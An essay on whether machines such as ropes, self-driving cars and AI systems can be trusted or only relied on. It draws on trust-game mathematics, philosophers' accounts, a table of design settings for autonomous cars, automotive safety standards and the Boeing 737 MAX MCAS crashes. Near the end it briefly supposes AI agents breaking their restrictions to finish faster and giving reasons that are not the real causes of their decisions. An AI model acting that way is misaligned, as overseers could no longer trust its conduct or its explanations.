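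We can multiply the two chances only if one sensor's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose one failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as water in a connector they share. The chance of losing both is then about a tenth of 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is 200 times the figure we get by multiplying. If every failure had a shared cause, the chance would be 1 in 2,000 again, and the second sensor would add no protection.

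Many shared causes of failure can be traced to the people in the chain. Two sensors from the same factory may have the same weak joints, and a mechanic who misaligns one may misalign both. Engineers can buy the second sensor from another supplier, or choose one that works differently, such as a camera alongside a radar. But if both specifications omit heavy rain, both sensors may fail in the same storm.

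The failure rate also leaves out mistakes in fitting the sensor. If garages misalign one sensor in 1,000, misalignment will cause twice as many bad readings as failed parts do, and halving the parts' failure rate would reduce the combined chance of a bad reading only from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 800. A manufacturer can at least measure a failure rate for a part, which is much harder for a whole car.

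### When it pays to trust a person

A climber counts on her rope and on her belayer, the partner on the ground who holds the other end and has to stop the rope from running out if she falls. The people who made and inspected the rope finished their work before she started climbing, but the belayer is still working. Throughout the climb, he can choose to watch her or look at his phone.

Economists study this kind of decision with a simple game. The trustor can take a sure payoff, S, or she can trust. If she trusts and the trustee honours her trust, she gets a higher payoff, H. If he betrays it, she gets a lower one, L. Let p be the chance that he honours it. Trusting pays on average when

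pH + (1 − p)L > S.

Subtracting L from both sides gives p(H − L) > S − L, and therefore

p > (S − L) / (H − L).

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, used payoffs of S = 10, H = 15 and L = 8 dollars, which put the threshold at 2/7, or about 0.29. Their participants on average wanted a higher probability than that before they would trust a person. With these payoffs a trustor can gain $5 and lose only $2, so it can make sense for her to trust someone who will probably betray her. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, reports that the sociologist James Coleman stated the same condition as odds. Coleman's trustor trusts when p/(1 − p) is greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain. Here that ratio is 2/5, so the threshold for p is again 2/7.

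The threshold for trust is much higher when the trustor has a lot to lose. Suppose a motorist at a green light values stopping to check the cross street at 10, driving through at 11, and a crash at −100,000. The threshold is 100,010/100,011, so she should drive through only if the chance that someone runs the red light and hits her is below about 1 in 100,000. Trusting strangers at a junction makes sense only because drivers almost always stop at red lights.

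This formula applies to objects as well as people. A climber could use it with p as the chance that her rope will hold. Ropes and people differ in what determines p. For a rope, p depends on the material and how people have treated it, and a rope gains nothing by breaking. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, the trustee gets 15 dollars for honouring trust and 22 for betraying it. The extra 7 dollars do not appear in the trustor's threshold, but they affect what the trustee is likely to do. A sensible trustor would look at them, though *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports that trustors often decide without doing so.

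James objects that Coleman's condition leaves p, the chance that the trustee proves trustworthy, unexplained. He proposes that it depends on the trustee's temptation, meaning the gap between the trustee's incentives and his character. In his model, an employer pays a worker a fixed wage. The worker can save effort by shirking, but he dislikes breaking his word, and some workers dislike it more than others. He does the work if he dislikes breaking his word at least as much as he values the effort saved. The employer can also pay to monitor him and fire him without pay if she catches him shirking. Monitoring makes him more likely to do the work, but it is an alternative to trusting him.

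Insurance, another alternative, changes the payoffs without affecting the trustee's choice. If free insurance raised L from 8 to 9 in the example above, the threshold would fall from 0.29 to 0.17.

The formula treats p as fixed, but trusting people can change how they behave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "therapeutic trust", as when someone gives a teenager an important task in the hope of making them more trustworthy. Such trust may be worthwhile even when p is below the threshold, because the formula includes only the payoff on this occasion. Checking on people can also damage trust. If someone says he trusts a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows her car, he no longer seems to be trusting her. A climber's confidence, by contrast, does not make her rope stronger, and she can inspect it as often as she likes without damaging her trust in it.

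### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a trust term

Both players take a risk in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas only the trustor does in the trust game. Kuipers presents the dilemma as a game in which two partners work together to earn rewards and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the table below, a player's own reward comes first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
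|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so two players who care only about their own rewards will both defect and get 1 each, even though they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

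Kuipers thinks the fault lies in the description of the game, because the rewards leave out trustworthiness. He proposes adding a reward for cooperating and a penalty for defecting. If both are equal to t, the player's payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 + t | 0 + t |
| **Player defects** | 5 − t | 1 − t |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + t > 5 − t, which means t > 1. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when t > 1 − t, which means t > 0.5. So when t is more than 1, cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

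Kuipers admits that this solution is not robust to the values chosen for the reward and penalty. In his earlier version, which counted years in jail, he chose a t of 1, and it worked. Two prisoners serve one year each if both keep quiet and three each if both testify. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves four. Testifying always saves one year, so any t above 0.5 is enough. But in the table of rewards above, a t of 1 produces only a tie when the partner cooperates, with 4 for either choice. If the prize for defecting on a cooperator were 50 instead of 5, t would have to exceed 23.5. In general, t must be more than half of the most that a player can gain by defecting.

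Kuipers accepts that the new table is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and says that this is his point. He thinks that when maximising utility leaves the players plainly worse off than they could have been, the model is likely to be wrong. As a general rule this goes too far. In the original table, each player does as well as she can given what the other does, and both still end up badly off. Fishing fleets can empty a sea in the same way. But he is right about many people. A model will predict their behaviour badly if it leaves out how ashamed they would be to cheat a partner.

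Some critics want the payoffs to include only objective things such as money or time in jail. Kuipers answers that a good poker player must judge her opponents' characters, including how willing they are to bluff. This is a good reason to estimate how much a partner cares about being trustworthy, but it doesn't give the player a reason to care about being trustworthy herself.

Kuipers says that a player who trusts her partner can confidently cooperate too, but in his table, the more she trusts him to cooperate, the more she gains by defecting. Defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If t is 0.75, she does better to cooperate with a partner who will probably defect, and to defect on one who will probably cooperate. If t is above 1, she cooperates even when she is certain that her partner will defect, so she does not need to trust him. The added term so defined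 represents trustworthiness better than it represents trust.

Trust matters again if the penalty applies only to betraying a partner who cooperated. Suppose that penalty is 4, and there is no other reward or penalty. Defecting now brings the player 1 whatever her partner does, while cooperating brings her 3 if he cooperates and 0 if he does not. The trust game's threshold applies with S = 1, H = 3 and L = 0, so she should cooperate if she thinks the chance he will cooperate is above 1/3.

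Many researchers have instead left the players selfish and had them play repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is a 50% chance of another, and that the partner cooperates until the player defects, then always defects. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of 6, because the game lasts two rounds on average. A player who defects from the start gets 5 in the first round and can expect 1 more after that, for the same total of 6. If the chance of another round is higher than 50%, cooperating gives a higher expected total.

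Kuipers considers such results fragile, partly because they can differ between finite and endless games. If both players know which round is last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. That removes the selfish reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Repetition also does little to explain why a driver stops for a stranger he will never meet again.

### What a trustor looks for in an agent

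Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's three factors help a trustor judge how likely a trustee is to do what the trustor counts on. A climber wants a belayer who knows how to hold a fall (ability), who cares whether she gets hurt (benevolence), and who pays attention because he said he would, even when he is bored (integrity). If she thinks there is a 99 percent chance that he can hold a fall and a 95 percent chance that he will be paying attention, the chance that he will catch her is about 94 percent.

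Benevolence and integrity can partly stand in for each other. A belayer who barely knows the climber but takes the job seriously may be safer than a fond friend who is easily distracted. Kuipers's reward for cooperating is closer to integrity, since the player gets it for what she does, however things turn out for her partner. We could represent benevolence by having her count each unit her partner gets as worth a fraction k of a unit to herself. In the original table, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3k to her and defecting on him is worth 5, so cooperating is better for her if k is above 2/3. With a defector, cooperating is worth 5k and defecting is worth 1 + k, so cooperating is better if k is above 1/4. A player who cares about her partner's gains more than two thirds as much as her own will therefore cooperate whatever he does.

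The political scientist Russell Hardin held that a person who trusts someone expects him to "encapsulate" her interests, making them to some extent his own. The belayer may want the climber to be safe because he is fond of her or wants to keep her as a climbing partner. In a book with Karen Cook and Margaret Levi, Hardin concluded that much successful cooperation involves no trust in this sense. Kuipers finds the definition too restrictive, close to "devoted love". Nickel, however, applies Hardin's idea to designers who stand to lose money or reputation if their products fail, even if they feel no affection for their users.

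If this kind of self-interest is enough for trust, Hardin disagrees with Baier, who did not count reliance on a shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits as trust. The difference matters when the incentive disappears, as when a company is about to close and has little reason to worry about its reputation. Customers who trusted it only because of that worry should now stop, while those with good evidence of its integrity may have reason to continue.

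According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. Neither attitude applies where there is no commitment. For example, a climber neither trusts nor distrusts a passer-by to hold her rope, because he never agreed to.

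On this account, people can trust engineers they have never met because the engineering profession has publicly committed its members to a standard of care. That commitment entitles people to expect such care, but to judge whether the engineers will meet the standard, they still need evidence of the engineers' ability and of their benevolence or integrity.

A player defects by choosing not to cooperate when he could have. A belayer defects if he looks at his phone when he could have been watching the climber. A rope cannot defect, because it does not choose. When a rope snaps, someone may have defected earlier, such as a manufacturer who knew about a flaw and sold the rope anyway. It is also possible that nobody did, and the climber was unlucky with a good rope.

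## Whether a choosing device can be trusted or only relied on

A self-driving car can choose to pull out in front of a cyclist when it could have waited, whereas a rope makes no choices. If the car hits the cyclist, it is not obvious whether the cyclist is more like a climber whose belayer looked away or one whose rope snapped.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, even when it makes decisions. The paper responds to ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" published in 2019 by an expert group set up by the European Commission. The guidelines ask for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Ryan accepts that we can trust the people and leaves room for trusting the organisations. He confines his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems designed for specific tasks.

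### Five components of trust

Ryan bases his definition of trust on three kinds of theory. On a rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you are counting on, whatever their reasons. On an affective account, such as Baier's or Jones's, you also expect them to act out of good will towards you. On a normative account, you expect them to do it because they ought to. From these he takes five components of trust: confidence, competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and a suitable motive.

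Someone travelling by car needs confidence that it will get her there. Ryan imagines a friend who promises to climb Everest with him but never carries out his grand plans. Ryan could not trust this friend to make the climb, because he doesn't expect him to do it. People can have this kind of confidence in AI, although half of the 1,000 Americans in one survey Ryan cites said they were fearful about it. He thinks this fear could fade, as it did with trains and telephones.

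She also has to believe that the car is competent to drive. The friend might be sincere about Everest but too unfit to reach the summit. Ryan regards competence as mostly an engineering matter, since AI that does a task badly now may do it well later, as happened with chess. The passenger also has to be vulnerable to what the car does, as she is at 100 kilometres an hour. Ryan points out that people who never chose to use AI, such as the cyclist, are vulnerable to it too.

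AI can therefore meet three of the five requirements, but Ryan thinks it fails the other two. On betrayal, he discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a future car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, but the robot refuses to run a red light and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to do anything else. Ryan agrees, and says that only a full moral agent can betray someone.

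The appeal to programming is weaker than it looks, because driving on was one of the actions the robot could select, and people's choices may have mechanical causes too. A better reason is that betrayal takes more than the ability to act otherwise. A belayer who looks at his phone knows that the climber is counting on him, and he can answer for what he did. A car's software may represent where the cyclist is and how fast she is going, but it does not understand that she is counting on it to wait.

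Ryan considers motive separately for each of the three kinds of theory. AI easily meets the rational account's conditions for trust, since none of them concern motives, but he thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. He uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it. If he stopped, he would disappoint them but could not betray them, because they had never trusted him. Ryan adds that people often trust more or less than past behaviour justifies, for instance when they sign a peace treaty with someone who has broken agreements before.

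AI fails the affective account because being counted on does not move it. Engineers can program it to display concern, but Ryan does not think it feels anything. On the normative account, a trustee has to be someone we can appropriately blame and who can tell when it would be right to break a trust. In Ryan's example, a friend asks him to keep a secret, which turns out to be that the friend has a kidnapped politician in his basement.

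The employer in Potter's example closely resembles a driver who stops at a red light only because he fears a fine. Others can still rightly blame the driver if he runs the light, though it would make no sense to blame his car. So good will seems a poor test of whether trust is possible, and the normative part of Ryan's case is the better one.

Nickel drew a similar contrast in a 2010 paper with Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes on whether the notion of "trustworthy technology" makes sense. If trust is only a rational choice based on what something will probably do, it applies to machines but hardly differs from judging them reliable. If trust attributes a motive to the trustee, it differs from reliance but is hard to apply to machines. Anyone who wants to call machines trustworthy needs a notion of trust between these two, and the replies to Ryan differ on what it could be.

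### The harm in talking about trust

Ryan thinks that speaking of trusting AI devalues trust between people, encourages us to see machines as human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use AI. He would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and put more effort into making organisations trustworthy.

He gives little argument for the warning about trust between people. Climbers talk about trusting their ropes, and their friendships don't seem to suffer. The warning about seeing machines as human is more plausible, though it applies better to some machines than others. A chatbot that tells a lonely person it cares about her may well lead her to expect good will, while braking software gives nobody that impression.

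Ryan's most serious warning is about responsibility. He says it would be absurd for a manufacturer to "shrug its metaphorical shoulders" after a crash and blame the car's autonomy. He also cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that when we hold an artefact responsible for what we designed it to do, we disown our responsibility for the design.

Whether talk of trust encourages this depends on how people understand the word. Someone who thinks we can trust only what we can blame may conclude, on hearing that a car is trustworthy, that the car is at fault when it crashes, while someone who means only that she has stopped watching the road won't. Using "reliable" instead offers limited protection, because a company can just as easily say that "the system" turned out to be unreliable. Calling a system trustworthy or reliable doesn't identify who tested it or decided to sell it.

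### Trusting ladders, robots and ropes

Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, disputes the usual view that people rely on inanimate objects but don't trust them. He thinks that some people do trust a ladder to hold their weight, and that mainstream accounts of trust either ignore such cases or rule them out. Other philosophers take him to mean that people shouldn't trust the ladder because doing so credits it with features that only an agent has. The trust can still be real even though the ladder is incapable of honouring it, just as a child can really be afraid of a harmless shadow.

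This separates what people do from what they ought to do, and it is compatible with most of Ryan's conclusion. Ryan accepts that people trust AI but says that all such trust is misplaced. Tallant's ladder therefore counts against the view that people never trust objects, but it doesn't support a company that wants to call its car trustworthy.

As Ryan reports the view of Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, AI does not meet the criteria for trust but can still give rise to "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" when it appears to us as something like another person. This depends on how the trustor sees the machine, whatever its real capacities. Ryan replies that quasi-trust is misplaced trust and may deceive people about what AI can do. Coeckelbergh's idea seems right as a description of how someone might feel about a robot with a face and a voice. But a designer can give a car a warmer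 voice without making it brake any better, so an appearance of trustworthiness is poor evidence that the car is safe to ride in.

Trust, in Nguyen's sense, is an unquestioning attitude, and it does not depend on believing that the machine has feelings. A passenger who reads a book while the car drives trusts it in this sense, even if she knows it has no feelings, whereas a passenger who keeps her hand near the emergency stop only relies on it. The attitude is a general disposition and comes in degrees, so the first passenger can glance up at a difficult junction without ceasing to trust the car. Nguyen thinks we need to trust in this way because nobody has enough attention to question everything. When we stop questioning a thing, we make it part of how we think and act, as when someone follows her online calendar without questioning it.

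Sanford Goldberg has suggested that when someone feels betrayed by a phone that fails, her feeling is directed at the company that made it. Nguyen answers that trust in an object is often separate from trust in its makers, and mentions learned algorithms that their own builders do not understand. His point is stronger for a self-driving car with a learned choice rule than for a rope. But even if engineers do not understand a system, they still decided to release it. The passenger may therefore be focused on the car, but any complaint she has should go to the company.

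Treating trust as an unquestioning attitude is also useful in practice. Nguyen quotes a manual for trail runners that advises them not to trust wooden bridges and stiles they have not tested. Runners often have no other way across, so they have to rely on the wood while paying attention to it. A driver using a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while she watches the road, should likewise rely on the system without trusting it. In a Level 4 car within its operating domain, she can stop watching the road and read a book. If we say only that both drivers rely on a machine, we leave out whether they need to watch the road, which is probably the difference that matters most for their safety. A driver still needs evidence about the car to decide when to trust it.

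### Intentions, functions and values

Other replies argue that machines can deserve trust. Georg Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI through Dennett's intentional stance. According to Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Starke's group agrees that something needs intentions to be trustworthy, but defines intentions loosely enough that artificial systems can have them.

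A system can have a goal without meaning anyone well. It may help a doctor to think of a diagnostic program as trying to find tumours, but it also helps a chess player to think of her computer opponent as trying to beat her. We can use intentions in this weakened sense to predict what a system will pursue, but a patient who wants to know whether the diagnostic program serves her interests still has to ask who set its goal and why.

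Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp have proposed that an AI system's function gives it obligations, and that a trustworthy system is one that fulfils them. We already talk this way about things without motives. For example, we say that a heart is supposed to pump blood, and that something is wrong with one that pumps badly. On this view, a car can be trustworthy without caring about anyone if it carries people safely, as it is supposed to.

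Such an account seems to include the rope too, since a rope is supposed to hold a climber and a frayed one fails to do what it is for. It also matters who decided the function. If a company built a video service's recommendation program to keep people watching, the program may do what it is for and still leave its viewers worse off. Its viewers are then counting on it to meet a different obligation from the one that comes from its function.

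Zanotti and colleagues begin by asking what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. They take seriously the charge that it is "conceptual nonsense", made by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group. The usual argument is that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or keeps its moral obligations. AI systems have no motives, good will or obligations, so they can't be trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues accept this description of present systems, but reply that trust in AI is a different notion from trust in people, though the two share a common core.

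Zanotti and colleagues find that trust in a person and trust in an AI system share three core features. The trusted party must be reliable, reliability alone is not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable in a situation whose outcome she cannot be sure of. Their example is someone who climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose gives the climber some guarantee, though she could still fall. Zanotti and colleagues think that values built into an AI system's design and use should give people a comparable guarantee.

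They take these values from the Commission's guidelines, which set seven requirements. Accuracy and resistance to attack come under only one of them, technical robustness and safety. The others include privacy, transparency, fairness, human oversight and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of programs that detect skin cancer. Some match or beat doctors in tests, but some did significantly worse on dark skin. These programs are also opaque, meaning nobody can reconstruct how they reached a particular diagnosis.

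The example shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead, but it is less clear that we need the word "trustworthy" to describe the problem. A program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and an engineer whose specification covered the whole range of patients would count those misses as a failure of reliability. Ryan could accept this without changing his position. Opacity is a separate issue from reliability, since a program could be accurate for everyone and still be impossible to explain. Oversight and accountability are also separate, but they mostly concern what people do with the program. Much of what Zanotti and colleagues want from trustworthy AI is therefore a demand on its designers and on the hospital.

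### What we lose if we cannot distrust machines

If machines cannot be trustworthy, they can't be untrustworthy either. Zanotti and colleagues point out that, on the view they oppose, calling a machine either one is a category mistake, like giving a colour to a number. Hawley's account has a similar result, since it ties distrust to commitments and a machine has none. Ryan says his conclusion is no reason to distrust AI, because there is a wide range between trust and distrust.

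If we say that devices can only be relied on, not trusted, people could lack the words for some complaints. Suppose an employer uses a program to screen job applications, and an applicant suspects that it marks down people who took time off to raise children. She can't decline to rely on the program, because the employer is the one relying on it and she has no say. She could call it unreliable, but it may be reliably doing what the employer wants. When she says "I don't trust it", she means that it ought to be better and that she is on her guard.

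There is a case for letting her keep the word, especially since the other side freely uses its opposite. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, by Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, quotes an analysis by Johann Laux and colleagues of why European regulation emphasizes trustworthiness so much. According to that analysis, people who trust AI will use it more, which unlocks its economic and social potential. If "trustworthy" can help to sell a program, its critics will want to call it untrustworthy. Saying so in public might even improve the program, because its designers would learn that people hold it to a higher standard than a rope. Trusting a teenager with an important task can similarly make them more responsible.

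Ryan's worry about responsibility makes this argument less attractive. On Nguyen's account, to distrust the program is to keep questioning what it does. This leaves the employer's responsibility intact, but it is not an accusation, so it does not express the applicant's complaint. Distrust in the full moral sense is an accusation, but against the program, and an employer might be quite happy to agree that the program had let the applicant down. She would do better to say that she distrusts the employer, who chose the program and can stop using it.

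But she may not know whom to distrust. The employer may have bought the program from a supplier, who may have trained it on another firm's records. She can still say "I don't trust this program" as a provisional complaint, which someone in the chain will have to answer once she finds out who did what. The argument from distrust is convincing to the extent that people need a way to complain about a machine before they can name a person. It would be a mistake to correct their wording, but it does not follow that a program can deserve the complaint.

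### Trust as a quantity, and trust in a network

Recent work has tried to stop looking for an extra factor that turns reliance into trust. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) treats trust as a property that all reliance has to some degree. The degree depends on how few resources the person uses for checking and how much she expects to gain.

Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob's reliance is appropriate when he follows the system's correct predictions and uses his own judgement when it is wrong. Suppose the system is right about 90 X-rays out of 100. If Bob follows it on 85 of those and correctly overrules it on 8 of the other 10, he has relied appropriately in 93 cases. In 5 cases he trusted his own judgement over a correct prediction, and in 2 he accepted a wrong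 one.

Suppose a colleague also scores 93 but spends five minutes on each scan, while Bob spends half an hour reading the manual and asking for second opinions. On this account the colleague trusts the system more, because her reliance is more efficient. Ferrario adds that reliance should be calibrated, meaning based on what the system can really do. This addresses the case of a colleague who skips the checks out of laziness and happens to be lucky, so her trust is high but has no basis.

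Researchers can measure these things in an experiment where they know the right diagnoses, which is an advantage over good will. The link between trust and expected gain is harder to accept. Suppose a passenger takes the same car along the same road on two days, and is equally confident in it and checks it just as much each time. On Monday she is going to a job interview and on Tuesday to buy milk. She has more to gain on Monday, so on Ferrario's account she trusts the car more that day, other things being equal. It seems more natural to say that she trusts it equally on both days but has more at stake on Monday.

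Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, thinks both sides of the older debate leave out morality. In her view, those who say we only rely on AI treat it like a shelf, while those who adapt theories of trust to fit machines tend to drop the moral part of trust. She contrasts a thermostat, whose failure leaves the house cold, with a self-driving car that takes children to school, where a failure may kill someone. Donati leaves open what the right account would be.

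A car's choices divide risk and convenience between people, which is a more promising reason to treat it differently from a shelf than its high stakes are. A bridge can kill more people than a car, and we only rely on it. A car that gives cyclists more room makes its passengers wait longer behind them, and we can judge that balance fair or unfair even if every part works perfectly. Moral questions about the car can therefore be about how it strikes this balance, while a shelf has no such balance to judge. But the people who can respond to criticism of the car are still its designers.

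Caltagirone and colleagues, writing about the European Union's AI Act, note that lawyers prefer to speak of reliability because an instrument cannot possess trust. They propose extending "trust" to AI by analogy and treating trustworthiness as a property of a whole network of people and artefacts, in which people still play a fundamental part. Regulations would then need a definition of trustworthy AI that covers everyone involved in making it and in producing the information it uses.

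Ryan had already answered a similar argument by Tavani and Jeff Buechner, who used the auction site eBay as an example. Ryan says that buyers rely on eBay's website and algorithms, but trust the company and its staff. Putting the algorithms in a network with trustworthy people does not make the algorithms trustworthy, just as a patient can trust a hospital without trusting its beds. This seems right, but it is hardly an objection to Caltagirone and colleagues, who themselves say that trustworthiness does not belong to the artefact alone. On both views, a regulator who examined only the software would miss most of what matters.

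### Whether the rope comparison still holds

Kuipers meant his comparison of AI with a climbing rope to hold only for the time being. He based it on a contrast with people, who routinely think about a situation in several ways at once and consider which suits it best. A manager may see a late delivery as a breach of contract and also as a sign that an old supplier is in trouble, and decide that the second matters more. In 2023 Kuipers thought AI systems used relatively simple models, however much they could calculate or look up. He suggested that companies and governments were clearer examples of artificial decision makers, because they can at least sometimes weigh one model against another.

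Language-model agents have fit this description poorly since they came into wide use. A user can ask one to look at the late delivery as a lawyer would, then as a business partner would, and to recommend which view to act on. It can also change its plan when a step fails. Nobody could write down a single fixed criterion for all this, the way a laboratory can write down the load a rope should hold.

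If people come to assess AI systems much as they assess one another, as Kuipers expected, they will look for ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is easy to apply to an AI system. Something like integrity is too, since we can see whether an agent keeps to its restrictions when breaking them would finish the job faster. Benevolence is much harder to apply, because an agent that produces kind words may have learned only that people like them. An agent can defend its decisions on request, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decisions.

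None of this refutes Ryan. We can watch how a system behaves and predict what it will do next without supposing that it could betray us, just as the women in Potter's example watch their employer. Kuipers forecasts how we will learn what to expect from machines, and that forecast can come true without machines meeting Ryan's conditions. However, Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, and a language-model agent that writes programs, plans journeys and answers letters is not obviously a system for a specific task, so applying his argument to it needs a separate defence. The part about feelings would be hard to defend or refute, but the part about blame would still apply to any agent that cannot answer for what it does.

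### Words, and whom to examine

Two passengers may agree that a car drives well, that it feels nothing, and that its company must answer for its mistakes. If one says that she trusts the car and the other says that he only relies on it, they disagree about a word, and so does some of the published dispute. Nguyen says that a walker who tests each step across a muddy field relies on the ground without trusting it. Ferrario would say that she trusts it very little, but both expect the same behaviour from her. Zanotti and colleagues admit that examples can't settle the matter, since philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust.

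Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. The passengers might disagree about whether it is safe to stop watching the road, or whether the car gives cyclists a fair share of it. They might also disagree about whether they need to know anything about the company, which is one way a choosing device differs from a rope.

Suppose a passenger has ridden in one company's self-driving cars for a year without any trouble. If she had used a rope for a year, she could infer a good deal about its present condition from its history. But one night the company replaces the rule its cars use to make choices. The car that arrives in the morning has the same sensors and number plate, but her year of journeys is now much weaker evidence of how it will treat a cyclist. She needs to know whether the people at the company are competent enough to test a new rule properly before installing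 it, and honest enough to tell her if something has gone wrong.

Someone who says we only rely on cars may look at the failure rate of the parts, while someone who says we can trust them may go by how well a particular car has behaved so far. Both may forget to ask about the company that makes the car. But good answers about the company are not enough. An honest and careful company can still release a learned rule that makes the car overtake cyclists too closely in heavy rain, because none of its engineers has ever seen this happen. To find the fault, someone has to examine how the car drives in the rain.

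## What designers decide in advance when a device chooses

When a company sends a new choice rule to its cars overnight, it has manufactured that rule, just as its suppliers manufactured the sensors. Kuipers (2018) explains in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that people give a robot its goals and planning methods, and the robot uses those methods to set smaller goals as the situation requires. A self-driving car on its way to a station may decide on its own to move into the left lane first, but its designers settle much of what shapes that decision in advance.

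### Seven settings

| Setting | A question for the designers of a self-driving car | Whose interests the answer can favour |
|---|---|---|
| Categories it can perceive | Is someone pushing a bicycle a pedestrian, a cyclist or neither? | Road users who fit a category, over those who don't |
| Alternatives it considers | May the car cross a solid white line to pass a cyclist? | The cyclist if it may, oncoming drivers if it may not |
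| Objective and weights | How much delay is worth a slightly lower risk to people outside the car? | Passengers if delay counts for a lot, people outside if it counts for little |
| Thresholds for acting | How likely must it be that a person is ahead before the car brakes hard? | The person ahead if a suspicion is enough, passengers and drivers behind if it is not |
| Operating domain | May the car drive in heavy rain? | The company and its customers if it may, other road users if it may not |
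| Fallback | If a sensor fails, does the car stop in its lane or try to reach the roadside? | Drivers behind if it clears the lane, people at the roadside if it stops at once |
| Handing back to a person | How much warning does she get before she has to take over? | The company if the warning is short, because it can offer the feature on more roads; the person if it is long |

A weight can hide inside a threshold. Suppose the software gives a probability p that a shape ahead is a person. Let M be the cost of hitting a person and F the cost of a needless emergency stop, in which the car behind might run into this one. If braking would prevent the collision, it has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

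p > F / (F + M).

If the designers count hitting a person as 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p, the probability that it will otherwise hit someone, is above about 1 in 10,000. Suppose an engineer tests several thresholds and chooses 1 in 100 because the ride feels smooth. By the same reasoning, she has treated hitting a person as only 99 times as bad as a needless stop. She would probably be horrified to learn this, since she considered only how the ride felt from inside the car and not the risk to pedestrians.

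### Faults and inadequate functions

Car engineers use separate international standards for broken parts and bad decisions. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when the system works as built but perceives or decides inadequately.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that goes dark because a soldered joint has cracked. It also covers a programming error that makes the brakes ignore a command, because the software does not do what its specification says. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera cannot pick out a cyclist against a low sun, or when the car overtakes a cyclist too closely because nobody specified a distance. It also covers misuse that designers could reasonably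 foresee, such as a driver watching a film instead of the road.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver or others could still prevent the harm. Hazards with the worst ratings require the most rigorous development. A fault gets a milder rating if an alert driver could easily handle it, but that reason doesn't apply to a car without a driver.

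Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They aim to make both known and unknown hazardous situations acceptably rare. The unknown ones are harder to address because engineers cannot write requirements for situations they have not thought of.

Learned choice rules make the two standards harder to tell apart. An engineer can recognise a programming error by comparing the program with its specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. If a trained camera system fails to recognise a man carrying a mattress, it may be unclear whether the system departed from its specification or the specification never covered him.

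### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft have their own safety standards, but the same distinction helps explain two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says the second crash followed a similar malfunction.

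Both planes had software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It used readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines had changed how the plane handled at steep angles.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, identifies several causes. As Bellamy (2019) summarises it, a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor combined with flaws in the design and certification of MCAS and with failures in pilot training and reporting. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, a fault in a tool that people in the maintenance chain could have caught.

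Boeing's designers let MCAS push the plane's nose down based on one sensor, although the plane carried two, so a false reading from that sensor could set it off. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. The designers also let MCAS reset itself after the pilots trimmed the nose back up, so it could start again a few seconds later if the reading was still too high. The FAA (2021), the American aviation regulator, treated the single sensor and the repeated commands as two separate safety issues.

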